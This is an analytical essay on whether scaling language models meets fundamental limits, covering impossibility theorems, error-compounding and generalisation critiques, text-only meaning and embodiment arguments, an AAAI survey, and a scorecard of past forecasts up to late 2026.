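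Later in 2024, Michael Guerzhoy identified the weak point in this argument. It works only if the learning method has to handle every source of examples that Hirahara's problem might contain, including ones designed to hide their pattern. Human behaviour is one such source, and van Rooij and colleagues don't show that it is among the hard ones. Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is also NP-hard, yet engineers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables, because the formulas that arise in chip design are far easier than the hardest ones.

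Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Anyone repairing it would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human-like behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the patterns that a particular learning system favours before it sees any data. A system whose biases suit human behaviour could learn that behaviour quickly and still fail on the artificial sources in the proof.

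This objection seems decisive against the theorem as an argument about AI. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, which would be right 0.001% of the time with 100,000 possible tokens. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that writing is only a small part of what people do, but they would then need to explain what makes the rest intractable, and their proof contains no information about human behaviour.

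### Papers that claim a general ceiling

Mohsin and colleagues make the broadest claims. In their abstract, they list five "fundamental limitations" of language models and promise to show where scaling "cannot progress". The theorems about hallucination support much less. The diagonal argument and the halting problem apply equally to a pocket calculator and to the largest model anyone could build, so nothing specific about scale follows from them. Another of their results, that a model of finite size can't reproduce every possible function, is true of anything finite.

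The proof that each model errs infinitely often also contains a mistake. It assigns question k to model number "k mod (k + 1)", which always equals k, so it produces only one error per model. The proof by Xu and colleagues does establish the result, because it allows any string of text as an answer.

The theorem on learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts has a more serious problem. Mohsin and colleagues state that a model needs at least on the order of (m/ε²) × log(m/δ) examples to bring its error rate down to ε with confidence 1 − δ. For a million facts, with ε and δ both at 1%, that is about 180 billion. But if the examples are correct and each fact is equally likely to come up, about 18 million random examples are enough, because the model only needs to see each fact once. The proof treats a standard estimate of how many examples are enough as the minimum required. The theorem is right that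 unrelated facts have to be learned one by one, but this concerns the supply of data.

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that if 2% to 3% of the claims in the training text are false, the hallucination rate can't fall below that level even with unlimited data. Suzuki and colleagues note that their positive result essentially holds despite errors in the data, as long as the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. If 97 documents give Canberra as the capital of Australia and three give Sydney, a model that chooses the most common answer will be right every time. It would be wrong 3% of the time only if it gave each answer as often as the documents do.

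*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* is more careful. For each task it defines a reliability ceiling, the fraction of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input resolves:

> R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone sees the input X, and I(X; Y) is the amount by which the input reduces it, both measured in bits. Suppose a customer's claim could belong to any of eight equally likely offices, so H(Y) is 3 bits, and the customer's message rules out six of them. The message supplies 2 of those 3 bits, so the ceiling is 2/3. No model can exceed it, because processing a message can't add information about the office that the message didn't contain. With two offices left, a model would pick the right one at most half the time, so the ceiling is not the same as the share of correct answers.

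Scale can't raise this ceiling, but search and other tools can when they supply missing information, such as the customer's file. They can't remove the subjective uncertainty discussed earlier. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, the ceiling is already 1, so the theorem sets no limit in the areas where people most often ask whether AI will surpass humans.

The evidence from tests is consistent with this picture but doesn't confirm it. On mathematics tests where progress has levelled off, the best scores are nearly perfect, but on most creative-writing tests they have levelled off well below the maximum. The paper presents this as evidence of subjective uncertainty, but harsh judges or weak models could produce the same pattern. Its conclusion also includes a warning that "scaling maximalism" will reach a plateau, but under the paper's formula this happens only when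 the model or the dataset far outgrows the other, as described earlier.

Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi, in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), reach a stronger conclusion with less proof. They argue that the error of language models falls so slowly with scale that reducing it to scientific standards is intractable. Like Toby Ord's argument, this describes diminishing returns under one method. It can't rule out methods whose error falls faster with scale, or programs that check a model's work. Coveney and Succi also suggest that the mechanism that lets models learn so much may cause errors to accumulate, but they present this as a likely explanation, not a theorem. They allow that future AI research might avoid the problem, so the "wall" of the title is a forecast about current methods.

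### Three checks on a theorem's reach

Some proofs don't cover models as people use them. Developers now let models write out long reasoning, run programs and search for information. A proof about a transformer that answers in one pass, or about a model that must rely on its training data alone, doesn't apply to such a system.

**Does the theorem concern the worst case or the typical case?** A worst-case theorem guarantees that some hard input exists, but not that anyone will ever encounter it. Suzuki and Guerzhoy both use this gap in their arguments.

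A mathematical limit on AI may also apply to people. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday, and presumably nobody can decide for every program whether it will stop. If people manage to do science and mathematics under the same limit, it can't be what prevents AI from doing them.

The table applies these checks to the main results.

| Result | Covers tools and written reasoning? | Worst or typical case? | Binds people? |
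|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass limit (TC⁰) | No | Worst case, on long inputs | Not directly, though people also need steps |
| Diagonal argument | Yes, unless a tool supplies the truth | Worst case | Yes, if human thought is computable |
| Halting problem | Yes | Worst case | Yes, if human thought is computable |
| Unseen arbitrary facts | No, if the model can look them up or abstain | Typical case | Yes |
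| Learning human-like behaviour | Not if tools give more than examples | Worst case | Children learn it, with inborn biases |
| Reliability ceiling | Yes, if information from tools counts as input | Typical case | Yes |

To prove that scaling must stop short of human ability, a theorem would have to cover models that use tools and written reasoning, concern typical tasks, and set a limit that doesn't also apply to people. None of these results meets all three conditions. A future theorem might, but it would probably have to use some specific fact about how language models learn, since proofs that ignore such facts tend to apply to every computer or every learner.

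## Do language models lack something that scale cannot supply?

No theorem shows that scaling must stop short of human ability, so the case that language models lack something scale cannot supply rests mostly on informal arguments. Critics name what is missing, such as reliability on long tasks or contact with the physical world, and explain why more data and compute would not supply it. The explanation is the more important part, because almost everyone agrees that current models lack something.

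### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun's best-known argument concerns the way language models write. They are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token at a time and base each on the tokens before it. Suppose each step has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, and the model can never get back. The probability that an answer of n steps is correct is then

> P = (1 − e)^n

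| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate e, but argues that it cannot remove the problem, because any rate above zero ruins a long enough answer. He was still making this case in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

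The algebra of the error-compounding argument is correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists its three assumptions: the error rate stays constant, errors are independent of each other, and the model can't recover from them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption.

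Even if all three assumptions hold, the formula doesn't establish a limit in kind. For a task of any given length, some error rate is low enough. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue for scaling. They calculate the length H at which the chance of success falls to s:

> H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

At a 1% error rate per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 0.1% it has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show accuracy rising only from 99% to 99.9%, even though the model could handle tasks ten times as long. LeCun's argument would need a further premise, that scaling can't push the error rate e below some fixed value.

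Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a long task, giving each one a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

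The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more it made at turn 100. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Larger models showed the same effect. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was therefore too optimistic for these models.

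Reasoning models didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one fatal error in 10,000 steps.

### What changes when a model can correct itself

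The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step (e), but a 50% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing it (r). In the long run, it is on track r/(e + r) of the time. This is 98%, however long the task, whereas the original formula gives 0.004% after 1,000 steps. Even a 10% chance of repair would keep the model on track 91% of the time. This helps only if the error can be undone, and a model that has deleted the wrong files, for example, may notice too late to recover them.

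Another way to correct errors is to ask several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing s moves is

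> P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 steps. A model that is right on 99% of steps would have essentially no chance of finishing without an error if it didn't use voting. Its chance would be 34% if the winning answer at each step needed a lead of three votes, and 99% if it needed a lead of four. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, completed the puzzle without errors using a lead of three.

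Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answer then wins the vote. It also requires somebody to divide the task into small steps, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy. But their experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that an autoregressive model can't complete very long tasks. The model succeeded with more inference compute, which is scaling in a broad sense.

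LeCun's formula also describes real models poorly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying numbers, using 200,000 prompts. Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a certain length and then fell, though less steeply than an exponential curve. They suggest that a model gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small inaccuracies add up without causing errors until they cross a threshold. Their own formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it fitted once they made the model follow a fixed procedure.

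Compounding error is still a practical problem wherever nobody can check the intermediate steps, but it is now a much weaker argument that scaling must fail.

### Do models fail on unfamiliar problems?

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples and badly on others. In one early example, a network was trained to copy binary numbers but saw only even ones, which end in 0. When it received an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. A person would have learned the rule "copy every digit", but training on more even numbers would not have taught the network that rule. Applied to language models, the argument is that more training text covers more situations, but new situations keep arising that no text has covered.

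Today's language models easily copy strings they have never seen, so the original example no longer holds. The general claim is harder to test, because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by using puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, a puzzle that involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and a river crossing in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present.

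Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, and found that the ordinary ones did as well or better on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers.

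Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the study marked models wrong for failing to solve it. A Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes cut their answers short to save space. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

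In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the tallest towers, and responded to the other criticisms. With eight disks, which require 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40, long before the model ran out of space. They also argued that writing a program for a famous puzzle shows little about reasoning, since the solution is probably in the training data.

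Both sides were partly right. Lawsen found a real mistake in the river-crossing test, but output limits can't explain an error at move 40. The later work suggests the models had the right method for the Tower of Hanoi but made mistakes carrying out the moves. Raju and Netrapalli supplied a simple rule for every move and shuffled the disks' labels so memorised solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy still fell as solutions got longer, and the fall matched their error formula, which assumes no failure of reasoning. Using voting, models then solved a version with 20 disks.

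The failures on small river crossings are better evidence for Marcus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Neither the length of the answer nor the impossible cases can explain this. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river crossing are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. If so, the models relied on familiarity more than a person would. Still, the study covers only a few models from early 2025, and it gives no reason why larger models, or models with more varied training, would have the same weakness.

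Marcus also looks for abilities that fail to improve with scale. In 2022, he cited a test of implied meaning, in which a model had to understand that saying "I wore gloves" can mean "I didn't leave fingerprints." The best model scored 80.6%, and for most models extra size barely helped. Marcus is right that a permanent ceiling at 80% on such a basic skill would rule out trustworthy AGI, but one year's scores can't show that a ceiling is permanent.

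Marcus (2025) makes a more careful version of the argument in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. He accepts that reasoning models can do well in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified data, but doubts that the same approach will work in the open-ended real world. This version explains why a gap might persist in open-ended tasks, where verified data is harder to generate.

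### Can text alone teach meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a more philosophical argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can eventually cut the cable and pass for one of the correspondents. It handles small talk well, but then the person on the other island reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

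Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system that has only encountered words cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus that knows language only from intercepting people's messages could not learn what "bear" refers to by intercepting more of them. On their account, more data would not remove this limit, because the relation is absent from text at any scale.

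The octopus example combines two claims. The first is that the octopus would give useless advice. It probably would, having overheard only two islanders' small talk, but language models have read a vast amount about bears, sticks and weapons, and they give sensible answers to such questions. The second is that even a useful answer would not involve understanding. Better answers can't refute this claim, so it doesn't imply that there is any task models will fail at. An argument from the octopus to a limit on ability therefore has to rely on the first claim.

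Models can also learn a surprising amount about a situation from text. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, cites a transformer trained on transcripts of Othello games. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3 D3", without the rules or a picture of the board, yet researchers could reconstruct the position of the pieces from its internal state. Learning to predict legal moves had apparently led it to keep track of the board. Othello is an easy case because the moves fully determine the position, whereas no text fully determines what happens on an island. Bender and Koller could also reply that a representation with the same structure as a board doesn't yet refer to any actual board.

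Many current models, unlike the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, learn from more than words. Developers also train them on images, and in reinforcement learning a model can run a program and learn from the result. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn from words alone, and they accept that other kinds of data could help. Developers can add such data without abandoning language models.

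### Does intelligence require acting in the world?

Richard Sutton, whose *The Bitter Lesson* is a standard text for supporters of scaling, became a prominent critic of language models in 2025. In a September interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, while animals and people learn by trying things and seeing what happens. An agent with a goal can learn whether it was right by comparing what it expected with what happened, but a text predictor learns only what somebody wrote next. Sutton therefore thinks scaling up human text goes against the bitter lesson, because it relies on human knowledge that will run out.

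The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) argues in its chapter on robots that text leaves out mundane facts readers already know, and that watching videos doesn't teach an agent how to act. Someone who sees people carrying umbrellas on wet days learns a correlation. They could test whether umbrellas cause rain by opening one and seeing that no rain follows. The chapter concludes that a body is sufficient but not strictly necessary for such tests, and it sees no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human-level abilities.

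The Decoder reports that Google researcher Adam Brown, in a debate with LeCun, defended next-token prediction by comparing it to evolution, which also follows a simple rule but has produced complex abilities. The comparison shows that a simple training objective needn't limit the result. It doesn't fully answer Sutton, because pretraining lacks the test against the real world that every organism faces in evolution.

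Reinforcement learning is a more direct answer to Sutton. A model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the failure is learning from the consequences of its own actions. Sutton's argument is therefore strong against pretraining alone but much weaker against the systems developers now build. The remaining limit is the supply of such experience. Laboratory experiments are slow, so a model gets far less experience of chemistry than of code.

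### Learning from less data

In another interview with Patel, in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first to an even greater degree. This would explain why they score highly on tests but make elementary mistakes in practical work. Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and expected a return to research with much bigger computers. Sutskever thinks a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

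Language models train on far more language than a person encounters. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 130 million by age 18. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. The sceptic in Patel's dialogue asks why a method that does so poorly with 20,000 years' worth of human input should succeed with two billion years' worth. A child who learns that the Earth goes round the Sun can immediately see the night sky differently, but a network may need to be trained on the idea many times in different contexts.

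People also learn from much more than words. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. On that measure the gap disappears, but blind children also learn to talk and reason, so the visual data can't be essential. Patel's believer replies instead that children start with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, whereas a large language model's training text takes up many terabytes, so evolution can't have passed on nearly that much knowledge. The genome could, however, specify a very good way of learning. If so, that supports Sutskever's call for research, since developers would have to find a comparable method. Enough scale might also produce one, as it has already given models some ability to learn from examples in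 a prompt.

Inefficient learning doesn't by itself prevent a model from reaching a given level of ability. A student who needs 100 times as many exercises can still pass the exam if the exercises exist. Inefficiency becomes a serious problem when examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or the unwritten habits of an office.

A related problem is continual learning. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so it starts every conversation with the same parameters and doesn't get better over months as a new employee does. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the lack of continual learning among the shortcomings the AAAI panel identified, along with the lack of a structured memory for past events and weak long-term planning.

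On a narrow reading of scaling, this is the most convincing limit in the debate, because a larger model's parameters are still fixed. But it restricts what a model can do only if no other mechanism can make up for it. A model can keep notes and read them later, search a record of past work, or take in months of documents at once, and developers can retrain it. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences, but they seem less suited to skills that people learn through practice and can't put into words. It isn't clear how many jobs depend on such skills.

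### What the AAAI survey found

The most widely quoted evidence of expert opinion on scaling comes from a survey in the same AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* paraphrased this scaling as adding more computing power and data to current models. The original wording is less specific, and respondents could reasonably have taken "current AI approaches" to include reinforcement learning, robotics or anything else in use at the time.

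AAAI received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots, for example, so the 76% may be based on considerably fewer than 475 responses.

AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The survey shows that doubt about scaling was a mainstream view among these researchers, not just the view of a few well-known critics. It doesn't show which arguments persuaded them, or whether they would answer the same way now. Some of their other answers may look wrong now. For example, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic,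 meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

### What the 2026 mathematics results change

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer checked the proof. In November, OpenAI proved that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected n², as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

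These results are strong evidence against compounding error as a fundamental limit. One invalid step spoils a proof, so a system that couldn't recover from errors would have had almost no chance of producing a long one. But mathematics allows checking, and as Miranda points out, a model working with a strict checker is a different system from one that writes without any feedback. LeCun's formula was about models without feedback. The proofs are little evidence of how reliable a model would be in a long negotiation, where no program can identify the first bad move.

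These results also refute the crude form of Marcus's argument, that models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read. The matrix result is the clearer example because the expected answer was wrong. The origin of the Navier–Stokes idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The results don't refute Marcus's 2025 version, which had already made an exception for mathematics and programming. Testing that version would require comparable achievements in a field where answers can't be checked automatically.

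The proofs leave the octopus argument largely unaffected. Mathematics depends less on experience of physical things than almost any other subject, so someone can accept every proof and still deny that the system knows what a bear is. But the proofs show that these systems can do mathematics at the highest level without whatever understanding they lack. The proofs also give Sutton some support, to the extent that the models learned mathematics by attempting problems and finding out whether they had succeeded.

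Sutskever's point about efficiency also stands. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about a century of continuous work. That is affordable when each attempt costs little and a computer can reject the failures, but it wouldn't help an AI surgical assistant that had to learn a new procedure from five operations.

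## Have earlier predictions of a limit come true?

Critics who think language models lack something essential have often predicted when progress would falter, and optimists have named years by which AI would match people. Many of those dates have passed, but few forecasters said what would prove them wrong. Progress could hit a "wall" in a model's loss, its test scores or its usefulness at work, and these three measures changed at very different rates from 2023 to 2026. Several forecasters were right about one measure and wrong about another.

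### Dates that optimists missed

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He had hand-written programs in mind, so the failure of his prediction is weak evidence about scaling. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within one or two years. In early 2026, leading systems still failed at simple tasks such as counting objects.

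*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person months. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculates that it overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. The group has since revised its forecasts.

### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus opened his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* with Hinton's remark about radiologists. Marcus accepted that bigger models predict text better, but argued that predicting the next word is a poor stand-in for understanding and that scaling laws are observed trends that may stop holding. He wrote that models larger than GPT-3 were already faltering on truthfulness and common sense, so returns might already be diminishing. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic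 methods.

Marcus gave no date or threshold for the limit he predicted, so the fairest test is probably the next generation of models, whose results count against him. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4, released a year after Marcus's essay, scored 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* had predicted more boldly that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 refute.

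MMLU also shows how easily a test's ceiling can be mistaken for a limit on the models. Understanding AI reports that scores rose only slowly after GPT-4, to 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 a year later. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating, which left these models little room to improve on the test.

Some of Marcus's essay has held up better. Models kept stating falsehoods confidently for years. Symbolic programs also checked the most important proofs of 2026, which is fairly close to the combination he recommended. However, the network had to find each proof, and the checker only accepted or rejected it.

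### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. According to Understanding AI's summary of the reports, *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

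SemiAnalysis replied that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should. By its account, Anthropic kept the model in-house and used it to generate training data and score answers, which made the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous large model and $15 for Sonnet, so once it could move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one, it would have had little commercial reason to sell the large one.

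OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its own figures now support The Information's account. The loss on the company's code fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by about 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, although OpenAI used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 may have improved slightly less than the usual scaling law predicts. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, which is the lowest loss a model can reach. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, but the company has since reached a loss of 0.76, so GPT-4's loss was at least 0.15 above the floor. The loss should therefore have fallen by at least 0.044, but it fell by 0.034. This check is rough because the formula's constants come from ordinary text and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens in the meantime.

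OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its pretraining run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, since OpenAI apparently built it on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o. GPT-5 was not a GPT-4 trained with a hundred times the compute, so its performance did not show that scaling had failed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the cause could have been engineering trouble rather than a limit on what a larger model could learn.

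GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Sceptics who said at the time that pretraining had stalled were right about OpenAI, although they hadn't seen the loss figures.

Yet measured ability grew faster in those years than before. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index, which combines many tests into one number, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person, grew 40% faster from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. But when Epoch AI examined four measures of ability, it found that progress on one of them, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, didn't speed up. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and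 developers may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

### The bear case of March 2025

The most detailed sceptical forecast of this period is a LessWrong post, Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025). Ruthenis found GPT-4.5 subtly better than GPT-4, particularly at writing, but not much better overall. The post accepted that scaling laws would go on holding for the loss and predicted that the loss would matter less and less:

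- GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would continue the pattern, with nothing "paradigm-shifting".
- Reinforcement learning would not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check.
- Reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked.
- No method then known would lead to AGI.

Ruthenis doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, but added that if it did, the other predictions might fail too. That exception now matters because in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Simon Willison, 2026). Together with the Navier–Stokes and matrix results, this proof refutes the prediction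 about discoveries, at least in mathematics.

The forecast for GPT-5 was right about pretraining, which OpenAI didn't scale up, but wrong about ability, which rose through reinforcement learning. The forecast for GPT-6 is harder to score because Ruthenis imagined a model with about 10,000 times the compute, possibly trained by 2029, whereas OpenAI gave the name to a model in 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a far lower loss than GPT-5.2, but the newsletter *AI #197* judged it more intelligent yet less useful in many ways, and its author mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. Ruthenis expected this kind of gap between loss and usefulness. The predictions about hard-to-check fields and AGI remain open.

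The table adds several forecasts from earlier in the debate. Where a forecaster set no test, it gives a reasonable one.

| Date | Prediction | Test | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Simon: machines will do any human work | Within 20 years | Wrong |
| 2016 | Hinton: deep learning will outperform radiologists | Within five years | Wrong |
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning may be near its limits | The next models barely improve | Wrong on test scores, better on truthfulness |
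| 2022 | Villalobos and colleagues: high-quality text will run out | Training sets reach the stock by 2024 | Right about demand, wrong about the stock |
| April 2024 | Musk: AI will be smarter than the smartest human | Within two years | Wrong |
| November 2024 | Press reports: larger training runs are disappointing | Small gains from the next large model | Right about GPT-4.5 |
| December 2024 | Sutskever: pretraining "as we know it" will end | Unclear | Too vague to score |
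| March 2025 | Ruthenis: later GPT models will bring subtle gains | No major new abilities | Wrong in mathematics |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project: AI will do months-long software tasks | By late 2026 | Far too high for real work |
| December 2025 | Dettmers: one or two more years of scaling | Gains end by December 2027 | Open |
| Early 2026 | Ord: progress from added compute will slow | Appreciable slowing from 2027 | Open |

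People remember forecasts that failed badly, so these examples aren't a random sample. Still, the sceptics were most accurate when they described a particular method at a particular company, as the press did in 2024, and least accurate when they generalised from one disappointing year to every later model. Most of the optimists' errors were about dates, and an ability that misses its predicted date may still arrive later.

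### The loss starts falling again

OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. In METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model, and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

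Toby Ord worries that the shape of this curve is an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have distorted the flat part of the curve. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice as many different tokens, so each covers slightly more text on average and is harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. That would exaggerate the earlier stall, but it couldn't produce the drop in 2026.

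A different artefact could explain the low loss of recent OpenAI models. If they wrote some of the code in the sample, or trained on similar code, they would predict it unusually well. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model is some evidence against this. It reached a loss of 0.819 on the same sample with the same tokenizer, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft presumably didn't train MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code, so a loss well below GPT-4's seems possible without such an advantage.

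Anthropic published a second curve in December. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than the earlier models, and it scores clearly higher on Anthropic's capability index than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

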